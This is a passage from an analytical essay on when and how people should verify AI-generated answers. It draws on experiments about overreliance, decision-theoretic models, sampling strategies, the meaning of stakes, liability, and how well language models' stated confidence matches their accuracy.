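That is true of only some legal tasks. Suppose a lawyer normally spends two hours finding relevant cases and an hour reading them. An AI gives her a list in a minute. She would have read the cases anyway, so checking the list this way adds no reading time, and she saves almost two hours, minus any time spent looking for cases that don't exist. But if she also has to be sure that the list contains every important case, she may have to repeat the search and save no time. Slaw's claim is right for work in which the lawyer would do the same reading with or without AI. Yuvaraj's conclusion is more plausible where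 completeness matters and there is no quick way to test for it.

The complaint about missing data is fair, but it applies to both sides. Slaw asserts that a first draft of "say 60% quality" saves meaningful time, and cites a study of firms without giving its figures. Without the ratio of checking time to working time for each kind of legal task, the paradox can justify caution about particular tasks but not blanket rejection of AI across a profession.

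### Whether people check more when checking is easy

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five maze experiments with 731 participants in all. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

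The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, with 50 squares on each side, participants who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of a check against its benefit, since following the line saves far more work in a big maze. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", participants accepted more wrong answers, about as many as those who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

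Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. But in the same maze experiment, highlighting the route, which made suggestions easier to check, had an estimated effect more than twice as large (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the statistical models).

However, a faster check is not always better. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The table gives the average time per judgement. The other columns are approximate figures calculated from each group's reported accuracy and the share of answers it accepted.

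| Help available | Seconds per judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% | 3.5 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 16% | 2.3 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 2% | 3.5 |

People checked fastest with the AI explanations, but they caught so few errors that each error caught took as much checking time as with the full article. The groups were about equally confident in their judgements. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy. Lists and summaries were harder to judge, and the group with AI explanations judged them less accurately than the group with the full article.

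The mazes and the articles probably gave different results because a line through a wall shows the mistake, while a paragraph defending an answer gives the reader another claim to trust. Irons and colleagues also told a small language model to justify each answer, although they told participants that a different AI would check it. A stronger model told to look for errors might help much more.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer. It separates three things that researchers often treat as one: scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). An airline passenger may doubt a chatbot's account of the refund rules and follow it anyway. The paper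 also distinguishes attempted from successful verification, because she may look for the rules and find the wrong page.

Nearly all of the 18 studies classified measure reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when people rely less on wrong answers, we often can't tell whether they found the errors or just became warier of everything. Few of the studies tested real organisations' chatbots, but the pattern resembles the one in the mazes. Source citations, which make checking easier, tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

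General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they improved error detection in three kinds of task. A rule that only tells people to be careful with AI is close to a general warning, while one that tells them to look up every citation gives them a specific check.

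### Rare errors and costly attention

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research on human vigilance showing that people are more likely to miss a signal as it gets rarer and the watch gets longer. As an AI gets better, its errors get rarer, so the person checking it faces the same problem. The 12 regular users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described a similar decline. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another began checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

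Visible mistakes may help keep people checking. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. The survey can't show which came first, because students who check more also find more of them. But if mistakes do prompt checking, a more reliable AI will give people fewer reminders to check.

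*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a decision-maker who chooses between two actions and gains 1 if she chooses correctly and 0 if she doesn't. She can think before choosing, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty she removes. The cost per unit, λ, is higher when thinking is harder for her, for instance because she is tired or rushed.

For an AI's answer, the two actions are using it and rejecting it, and μ is her initial belief that it is right. She does best to use the answer without examining it if μ is above e^(1/λ)/(e^(1/λ) + 1), and to reject it without examining it if μ is below 1/(e^(1/λ) + 1). With λ = 0.5, these thresholds are about 88 and 12 percent. With λ = 1, they are about 73 and 27 percent, so she examines fewer answers when attention takes more effort.

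Between the thresholds, she thinks just enough to make the right choice 88 percent of the time (for λ = 0.5), however reliable the AI is. If the AI is right 60 percent of the time, the formulas imply that she catches 81 percent of its errors. Out of every hundred answers, she uses 7.5 wrong ones and rejects 4.4 right ones. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, she catches only 24 percent of its errors, uses 11.4 wrong answers and rejects 0.5 right ones. She makes 11.9 mistakes per hundred either way, but with the more reliable AI, more of them come from using wrong answers.

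She is still better off, because she spends about four fifths less effort and the model counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. An employer who is harmed mainly when staff act on wrong answers would judge the result differently. Once the AI's reliability exceeds 88 percent, she stops checking and uses every answer. The only errors left are then the AI's own, so further improvements do reduce the number of errors.

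Boyacı and colleagues study a machine that examines part of the evidence and reports what it finds. They prove that the machine's input never lowers the expected accuracy of the person deciding, but it can increase false positives and mental effort. Effort can rise when, for example, a positive report leads her to look closely at a case she would otherwise have dismissed without thinking. Boyacı and colleagues assume that she knows the probabilities and divides her attention optimally, but real users often don't. The programmers who missed hidden defects were often highly confident, and some had looked at evidence of a defect and misread it.

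### Who pays for the checks

The same check is harder for some people than for others. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work they do because AI systems fit their circumstances badly. An answer is harder to check when mobile data is expensive, connections are unreliable, or local reference works are scarce or behind a paywall. Answers may also need more checking because the systems learned less about African institutions and languages.

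Among the 385 people the researchers could classify, 52 percent reported cultural or language problems and 43 percent reported problems with connections, devices or data costs. About a third reported unreliable or locally irrelevant answers. Of that third, 91.5 percent said they verify what AI tells them, compared with 80.8 percent of the others. People who reported more kinds of problems tended to consult more sources, but the correlation was weak (0.147). Problems with connections and data costs had little or no association with checking, perhaps because looking up another source requires the same connection.

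Oyemike and colleagues did not measure how much time or money people spent on checks, and they had no comparison group in a richer country, so their survey gives no direct estimate of how much more these users spend. It does suggest why one rule for handling a chatbot's answers may suit some users and not others. When sources are scarce, checking takes more time or money, which is a reason to reject the answer, but working out an answer without AI is also harder. Someone with poor access to sources may therefore do best to accept an answer that someone with better access should check.

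*AI Debt* (2026) argues that people who don't check their AI-generated work shift the burden of checking onto judges, teachers and colleagues. Courts sometimes shift the resulting losses back to the party that didn't check. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

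### Checking everything or a random sample

Someone with many similar answers can check just a sample of them. In Gogovi's course at Lehigh University, students verify every reference that a general chatbot produces from memory. When a tool extracts information from papers it can read, they check only a quarter of the results, spread across the different kinds. Gogovi argues that extraction produces far fewer errors, so checking it as thoroughly would waste time. The reasoning is sensible, but Gogovi did not test the 25 percent figure, and the error rates behind the rule come from older work.

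Suppose an analyst has 200 figures that an AI extracted from company reports. Each takes two minutes to check, and a check catches 90 percent of errors. Checking all 200 takes 400 minutes, and checking a random sample of 50 takes 100. The table compares a good batch with a bad one.

| Wrong figures in the batch | Left after checking all 200 | Left after checking 50 | Extra minutes per additional error caught |
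|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (2%) | 0.4 | 3.1 | 111 |
| 40 (20%) | 4 | 31 | 11 |

The sample removes few errors in either case and is mainly useful for showing which kind of batch she has. She would find about nine errors among the 50 figures in the bad batch, and usually one or none in the good batch. If the sample looks bad, she can check the other 150 figures, and otherwise she can skip them. In the good batch, the extra checking is worthwhile only if an undetected error would lose her at least 111 minutes more than correcting it now would take.

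A clean sample is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if her checks were perfect, a sample of 50 would miss all four errors in the good batch 31 percent of the time. If the batch had ten errors, the sample would still miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. If a single wrong figure could do serious damage, she should check every figure.

The sample also has to be random, but many people check whatever looks odd. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verify AI output and 51 percent said they do so selectively. One explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." Checking this way misses errors that look plausible and gives little indication of how common they are.

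Checking only some of an AI's answers can save a lot of work if the reviewer has a better way to choose them than how they look. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. The amount of checking a system needs therefore depends on more than its average accuracy, probably including how well the reviewer can tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

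## Whether people can tell good AI advice from bad

In theory, even a user who is not especially good at telling good answers from bad has no reason to ignore free advice, because she can give it as little weight as it deserves. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people can do this.

### Why free advice should never hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who chooses by expected value should never expect to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. He was addressing the question of why we should prefer to act on probabilities that take more evidence into account. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

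An example with two possible states of the world shows how the proof works. Suppose the house seller either qualifies for a tax exemption or doesn't, and she thinks the chances are even. If she claims it, she gains $4,000 if she qualifies and loses $6,000 in penalties and fees if she doesn't. If she doesn't claim it, she gains and loses nothing. Without advice, claiming has an expected value of 0.5 × 4,000 − 0.5 × 6,000 = −$1,000, so she doesn't claim.

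Now a chatbot offers her a free answer, which is right 80 percent of the time whether or not she qualifies. The table shows the probability of each combination of eligibility and answer, and how much claiming contributes to her expected gain in each case.

| Chatbot's answer | She qualifies | She doesn't qualify | Contribution from claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You qualify" | 40% | 10% | A = 0.4 × 4,000 − 0.1 × 6,000 = $1,000 |
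| "You don't qualify" | 10% | 40% | B = 0.1 × 4,000 − 0.4 × 6,000 = −$2,000 |

If she doesn't read the answer, she has to make the same choice in both rows, so she can expect at most the larger of A + B and zero, which here is zero. If she reads it, she can choose separately in each row, so she can expect the larger of A and zero, plus the larger of B and zero, which here is $1,000.

The second total is never smaller than the first. Its two parts are each at least zero, so their sum is too. The parts are also at least as large as A and B respectively, so their sum is at least A + B. This holds whatever the dollar amounts or the chatbot's accuracy.

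Advice that would not change her choice is worthless but harmless. If a chatbot were right 55 percent of the time, for example, she would do better not to claim, whatever it answered. If she knew that a chatbot was right only 10 percent of the time, it would be worth $1,500 to her, more than the chatbot in the table, because she could do the opposite of what it suggested.

Ahmed and Salow set out the theorem's conditions in *Don't Look Now*. Looking must be free in every respect, including time and missed opportunities, and must not affect the facts on which her choice depends. She must also know that she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best option. The theorem concerns what she can expect beforehand, so a particular answer may still mislead her. It applies even to a source that intends to deceive her, if she gives that possibility its proper weight.

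Philosophers have found exceptions. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts an earlier example in which a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She can first read a free summary of the novel's plot, but it would spoil the novel, which she would otherwise enjoy more than the biography.

Ahmed and Salow describe someone who glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions. She can see its position only to within one step. For 60 cents she can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. If the hand is at 53, her glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. Wherever the hand points, she will choose the losing bet if she looks. The example relies on disputed claims about what she learns from a blurred glance, and it has little in common with written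 advice, which people can reread.

Outside such cases, rejecting all AI advice makes sense only if the advice takes more attention than it is worth or the reader is likely to misuse it. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that information can leave people worse off if they take it at face value, forget things or indulge in wishful thinking.

In the tax example, if the house seller does whatever the chatbot suggests, her average gain is $5,000 × r − $3,000, where r is the chatbot's accuracy. When r is below 60 percent, this is negative, and she would do better not to read the answer. Someone who knows she tends to follow whatever she reads can therefore have a good reason to refuse free advice.

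### What people do with wrong advice

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) deliberately gave people wrong answers to find out how they use bad advice. They asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose minor details that little online text was likely to mention, and the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always reply "I don't know".

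Only some participants had access to the AI's answers. In most of the five experiments they could choose whether to look, but in Study 4 the advice appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and earned or lost nothing for saying "I don't know".

| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
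|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI almost never admitted that they didn't know an answer. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those with the AI were right 9.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 27.5 percent for those without it. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, these participants rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

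People who had the AI answered more questions but gave fewer right answers in total, so some must have followed it instead of giving right answers that they knew or could have guessed. This is surprising, because earlier research on advice found that people usually give other people's opinions too little weight.

Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. In Study 3, people with access to the AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions when paid and 5.3 when unpaid, and those who were paid overrode it more often. Marcoccia and her colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

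The paid group in Study 3 fell far short of Good's ideal reasoner. Without AI, they were right on 27 percent of questions and wrong on about 32 percent, and lost half a cent per question on average. With AI, they were right on 16 percent and wrong on about 76 percent, and lost 6 cents per question. The advice was free and optional, but they would have lost less by following a rule never to look at it.

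Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether an AI was right. Participants who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither time pressure nor payment eliminated the effect. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

### How far this applies to ordinary use

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" replies can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has found chatbots mostly right about films may reasonably follow one, even if it turns out to be bad. The researchers tried three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the same questions. All three failed the hardest one, about a character's car, but were often right on the others.

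The same habit would be useful with a better AI. Under the payment rule in Study 3, a person who copied every answer from an AI that was right slightly less than half the time would have done better than the average person without AI. The experiments therefore show that people often fail to notice that an AI is unreliable, but not that their usual way of using AI makes them worse off. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people are as quick to stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is mostly right. They also did not record whether people who overrode the AI had looked up the answer elsewhere.

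If the trouble is a mistaken belief about how good the AI is, correcting the belief should help. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess and could then switch to it. The AI was right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, depending on the group, compared with 33 percent for a random guess.

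When participants did not know the AI's accuracy, they did worse with the worst version than they had alone. When the researchers disclosed its accuracy, participants relied on it less and the drop disappeared. The best version helped whether or not participants knew how good it was. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people relied too much on the weaker versions because they expected those versions to be better than they were. In this setting, disclosing the AI's accuracy gave people the same protection as rejecting all its advice, while still letting them benefit from good advice.

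An AI's manner can also mislead people about its quality. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

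Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose to click it, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those with a choice clicked. They may already have been more suspicious, so it's hard to tell how much the optional button itself lowered their trust. Because every answer was false, the experiment also can't show whether a less chatty AI helps people pick out errors or just makes them doubt everything. Still, friendliness is no evidence that a medical claim is true, so people who respond to it are judging the advice by the wrong cue.

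### Why accepting a wrong answer may not be a mistake

Researchers commonly count any acceptance of wrong AI advice as overreliance and any rejection of right advice as underreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition has no proper statistical basis and produces contradictions. In many studies, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, but the usual definition suggests that they rely on it too much, because their main error is accepting wrong advice.

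Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, the AI is right on 90 of them, and she has no way to tell which ten it got wrong. She does best by following the AI every time. She will accept ten wrong answers, but each of those decisions was reasonable given what she knew.

Guo and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. They then ask how much she loses by relying on it too much or too little (reliance loss) and how much she loses by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

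Suppose the user and the AI disagree on another 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. Sixty are routine cases, and the AI is right in 50 of them. The other 40 are unusual cases, and the AI is right in only 10. The user can tell which kind each case is.

| How she chooses | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 40 |
| Always follows the AI | 60 |
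| Follows the AI in routine cases only | 80 |
| Follows the AI 70 times, in the best 70 cases | 75 |
| Follows the AI 70 times, in cases picked at random | 54 |

She can get at most 80 answers right. If she follows the AI 70 times instead of the ideal 60, she loses at least 5 right answers, which is her reliance loss. If she also picks those 70 cases at random, she loses another 21, which is her discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the improvement that good judgement could bring over the better of the two blanket policies, here 80 − 60 = 20, which gives 0.25 and 1.05. The sum exceeds 1, so she would do better to follow the AI every time.

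Suppose a warning persuades her to follow the AI only 60 times. Her level of reliance is now ideal, but if she still picks the cases at random, she gets 52 right instead of 54. Making people more cautious can therefore make their decisions worse if it doesn't help them see where caution is needed. This may partly explain why the warning that Peters and Scharlau tested brought no improvement.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from earlier experiments, including one in which Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission test questions and advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers led people to accept more of them, both right and wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but that this did little harm. Most of the loss came from misjudging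 when to follow it.

In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal reasoner would have gained little by sometimes overruling the AI, and the participants did worse than if they had always followed it. Telling people how accurate the AI was helped more than showing them which words had influenced it. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but those told its accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it.

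The main estimates of how much better people could have done are probably too high. Guo and colleagues assumed that an ideal reasoner could learn from the data in each experiment exactly when the AI would be right, although some of those outcomes were presumably due to chance. They report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

### Choosing among good and bad systems

People often have to decide whether to use an AI before seeing any of its answers. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied this choice by creating a market with both good and bad systems. Each of their 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. A correct decision earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence.

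For each decision, participants could answer for themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90 percent of the time and the bad ones 15 percent. Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that people would be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Participants did not know how many were bad, but they learned after each decision whether the answer was right. The ten systems changed with every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

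Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. A low label therefore always meant a bad system, but a high label could mean either.

The table gives the published expected gain from delegating a decision instead of making it oneself, followed by what people did. The share of decisions delegated is calculated from the paper's data and combines the groups with and without labels.

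| Bad systems in the pool | Expected gain, names only | Expected gain, with labels | Decisions delegated | Delegated to a bad system, names only | Delegated to a bad system, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 4.5 coins | 8.79 coins | 60% | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 of 10 | −3 coins | 3 coins | 48% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 9 of 10 | −8.25 coins | −4.875 coins | 33% | 92.2% | 84.5% |

With three bad systems, a random pick is right 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 15 = 67.5 percent of the time, which beats the 55 percent that people were supposed to manage alone. With six bad systems it is right 45 percent of the time, and with nine only 22.5 percent. People who saw only names should therefore always have delegated in the best pool and never in the other two. (These accuracies imply gains of 3.75, −3 and −9.75 coins, which differ slightly from the published figures but lead to the same choices.)

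Labels change the best policy only in the middle pool. There, two thirds of the systems with a high label are good, so picking one of them gives a right answer 65 percent of the time. In the pool with nine bad systems, only a quarter of the systems with a high label are good, so never delegating is still the best policy, even for someone who uses the labels perfectly.

People delegated less as the pool got worse, but they adjusted far too little. They still handed over about a third of their decisions when nine of the ten systems were bad. People given the best pool overestimated the number of bad systems, while those given the other pools underestimated it. Their estimates barely improved over 30 rounds, even though they found out each time whether the answer was right.

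Labels helped people choose a better system but had no clear effect on how often they delegated. People with labels earned 36 more coins per ten decisions than people without them when the pool had three bad systems, and 24 more when it had six. With nine bad systems, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

A separate group of 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, which they could identify with certainty. Anyone who expected to be right less than 90 percent of the time should have delegated every decision to the good system. Erlei and colleagues put the expected gain from doing so at 12 coins per decision. People delegated only 57.7 percent of decisions and lost an average of 147 coins as a result. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

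This looks like the opposite of what Marcoccia and colleagues found, perhaps because the tasks differed. In the film experiments, people saw a plausible answer to a question they found hard and only had to copy it. In the market, they had to hand over a decision before seeing the system's answer. People may resist delegating to AI in general but still accept a specific answer once they see it.

People who saw only names would have earned more by never delegating than by using their own judgement when most systems in the market were bad, but less when most were good. Based on the published payoffs, never delegating would have gained them roughly 2.7 coins per decision when nine systems were bad and 1.4 when six were bad, but lost them about 2.7 when only three were bad.

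Erlei and colleagues made the bad systems extremely bad. A coin toss would answer half of these questions correctly, and a system that is right 15 percent of the time would be very useful to anyone who knew to reverse its answers. Participants also could not check an answer before using it. The experiment is best read as evidence about how people decide whether to rely on an unfamiliar system, where their sense of the general quality of AI matters most.

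### Whether an AI's stated confidence helps

People could tell good answers from bad with almost no effort if an AI reliably indicated how likely each answer was to be right. For the taxpayer, a check takes 40 minutes and a wrong answer loses her 300. Her chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, so her best blanket policy is to ignore it, at an average total of 50 minutes per question. If the chatbot marked 60 of every 100 answers as "sure" and was right on 95 percent of those and 57.5 percent of the rest, its overall accuracy would still be 80 percent. But she could then accept the "sure" answers without checking them and work out the others alone, which would lower her average to 0.6 × (0.05 × 300) + 0.4 × 50 = 29 minutes.

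Researchers call an AI calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence. The taxpayer also needs it to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. A chatbot that stated 80 percent confidence in every answer and was right 80 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help her tell which answers were right. An overconfident chatbot that gave 99 percent to right answers and 95 percent to wrong ones could still help, if she knew how to interpret the numbers.

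Tests in 2026 suggest that some models state their confidence much more accurately than others. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models how sure they were of their answers and graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The most accurate model did not have the best-calibrated confidence. Several models answered a reasonable share of questions correctly but still scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right.

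*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two models. The stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 98 percent, but only about 82 percent of its answers were right. A reader who trusted the stated confidence would expect one wrong answer in fifty, but the actual rate was about one in six. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

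The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much larger on much harder questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. It gave itself a 61.7 percent chance on average but succeeded 10.3 percent of the time. Its Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50 percent every time.

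The way Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems probably widened the gap. If a model's estimates contain random errors, picking the problems with high estimates will also favor those it has overestimated most. The same can happen when a user asks a chatbot which of her tasks it could do well and gives it the ones it is most confident about. The result is weaker evidence about everyday questions, which are usually far easier than open problems in mathematics.

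The most discouraging evidence about sorting good answers from bad comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which studied how six leading models judged the age of a text's author. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was good. This was one unusual task, and confidence may be more informative where models have firmer grounds for an answer.

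The same paper cites research by Xie and colleagues that traces some of the overconfidence to training. Training models to imitate examples tends to produce calibrated confidence, while rewarding them for high-scoring answers tends to make them overconfident. If that is right, more accurate models won't necessarily give better confidence estimates, because the training that improves their answers may distort the estimates.

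Weaker models can be far more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) examined models that correctly answered only 16 to 29 percent of a set of ten-choice questions. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Someone used to Fable 5 would therefore trust these models far too much, while someone who had learned to discount their confidence would be too sceptical of Fable 5.

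*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations in which different ways of asking a model for its confidence produced very different results and no single method was always best. It also points out that a model with well-calibrated confidence can still make many avoidable errors if it answers even when its confidence is low. The reader then has to check or discard the low-confidence answers herself.

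Stated confidence may also be less useful in some languages than in others. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with the probability a model internally assigns to its chosen answer. On a set of general-knowledge questions in African languages, stated confidence typically differed from accuracy by 56 percentage points, and the internal probability by 43. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated. Most chatbot users see only the stated confidence, so people who ask in these African languages have to rely on the less well calibrated measure.

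## How stakes and subject change the answer

A reader who can't reliably spot an AI's wrong answers still knows what her question is about and what a mistake would do to her. Rules about AI advice often use these two facts, restricting the advice in subjects where AI does badly or where the stakes are high. But "high stakes" can mean at least four different things, which affect the choice in different ways.

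### Four things called high stakes

The size of the loss is the simplest factor. In the tax example, a loss ten times larger favoured checking, because checking left the fewest errors. Someone with little time to check should therefore use it where errors do the most harm.

*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on 200 simulated users, who read lists of human-written and AI-written answers. They accepted, verified or discarded each answer depending on their trust in that kind of source, the effort they had left and the stakes of the subject, which ranged from 0.20 for casual explanations to 0.95 for medicine. They verified 34.5 percent of answers and scored 0.122 for regret in high-stakes subjects, against 0.171 for users who accepted everything. Users with unlimited effort verified twice as many answers but lowered regret by only about another 4 percentage points. Because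 the users were simulated and the accuracy of each source came from earlier research, the result shows what selective checking could achieve rather than what people do.

When a loss is reversible, meaning that someone can undo it once the mistake comes to light, less checking is needed beforehand because later events may reveal the mistake. Suppose a wrong answer could lose the taxpayer 3,000 minutes, but nine times in ten she would notice in time and fix it in 30 minutes. An error then loses her 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 327 minutes on average. If the other numbers in the original example stay the same, the longest check worth doing takes about 37 minutes. If she could never undo the error, a check of up to 202 minutes would be worth doing.

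A patient also has reason to be warier of some advice from the same system than of the rest, because some mistakes are irreversible. If she wrongly postpones an elective operation, she can usually have it later, but she can't undo one she didn't need. So advice to do something permanent deserves more checking than advice to wait, unless waiting could also do permanent harm, as with a stroke that doctors can treat only in the first few hours.

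The person who decides whether to check AI advice may not be the one who bears the loss if it is wrong. A lawyer who ignores the time that judges and opponents waste on invented citations in her filings will check too little. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court made a lawyer pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing counsel had spent on AI fabrications.

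Personal liability is the penalty the decision-maker herself faces, which may bear little relation to the harm. In The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, the lawyer received a fine, while the client was trying to overturn a murder conviction. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes an expert who calls that sum the highest any Canadian court or tribunal has imposed. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found a much lower median of $3,000 across the 158 US entries in a public database that involve lawyers and give a dollar figure.

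A penalty of that size is a weak reason to check. If an hour of checking costs a lawyer $300 of her time, a $3,000 penalty justifies it only if skipping the check raises her chance of being penalised by at least ten percentage points. The threat to her career probably matters more. The Alabama court also recommended that the state bar find the lawyer in that case incompetent to practise.

### When liability turns a professional against good advice

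Liability can also make a professional too cautious. Suppose an adviser makes a mistake in 4 percent of cases when she uses AI and checks its work, and in 10 percent when she works alone. Both methods take her the same time, and each mistake costs the client $10,000. The client's expected loss per case is $400 with the AI and $1,000 without it.

Now suppose the adviser pays $5,000 if a mistake came from an AI but $1,000 if it was an ordinary slip, because regulators and colleagues forgive ordinary slips more readily. Her own expected loss is 0.04 × 5,000 = $200 with the AI and 0.10 × 1,000 = $100 without it. If she considers only her own position, she should refuse the AI, although this more than doubles the client's expected loss.

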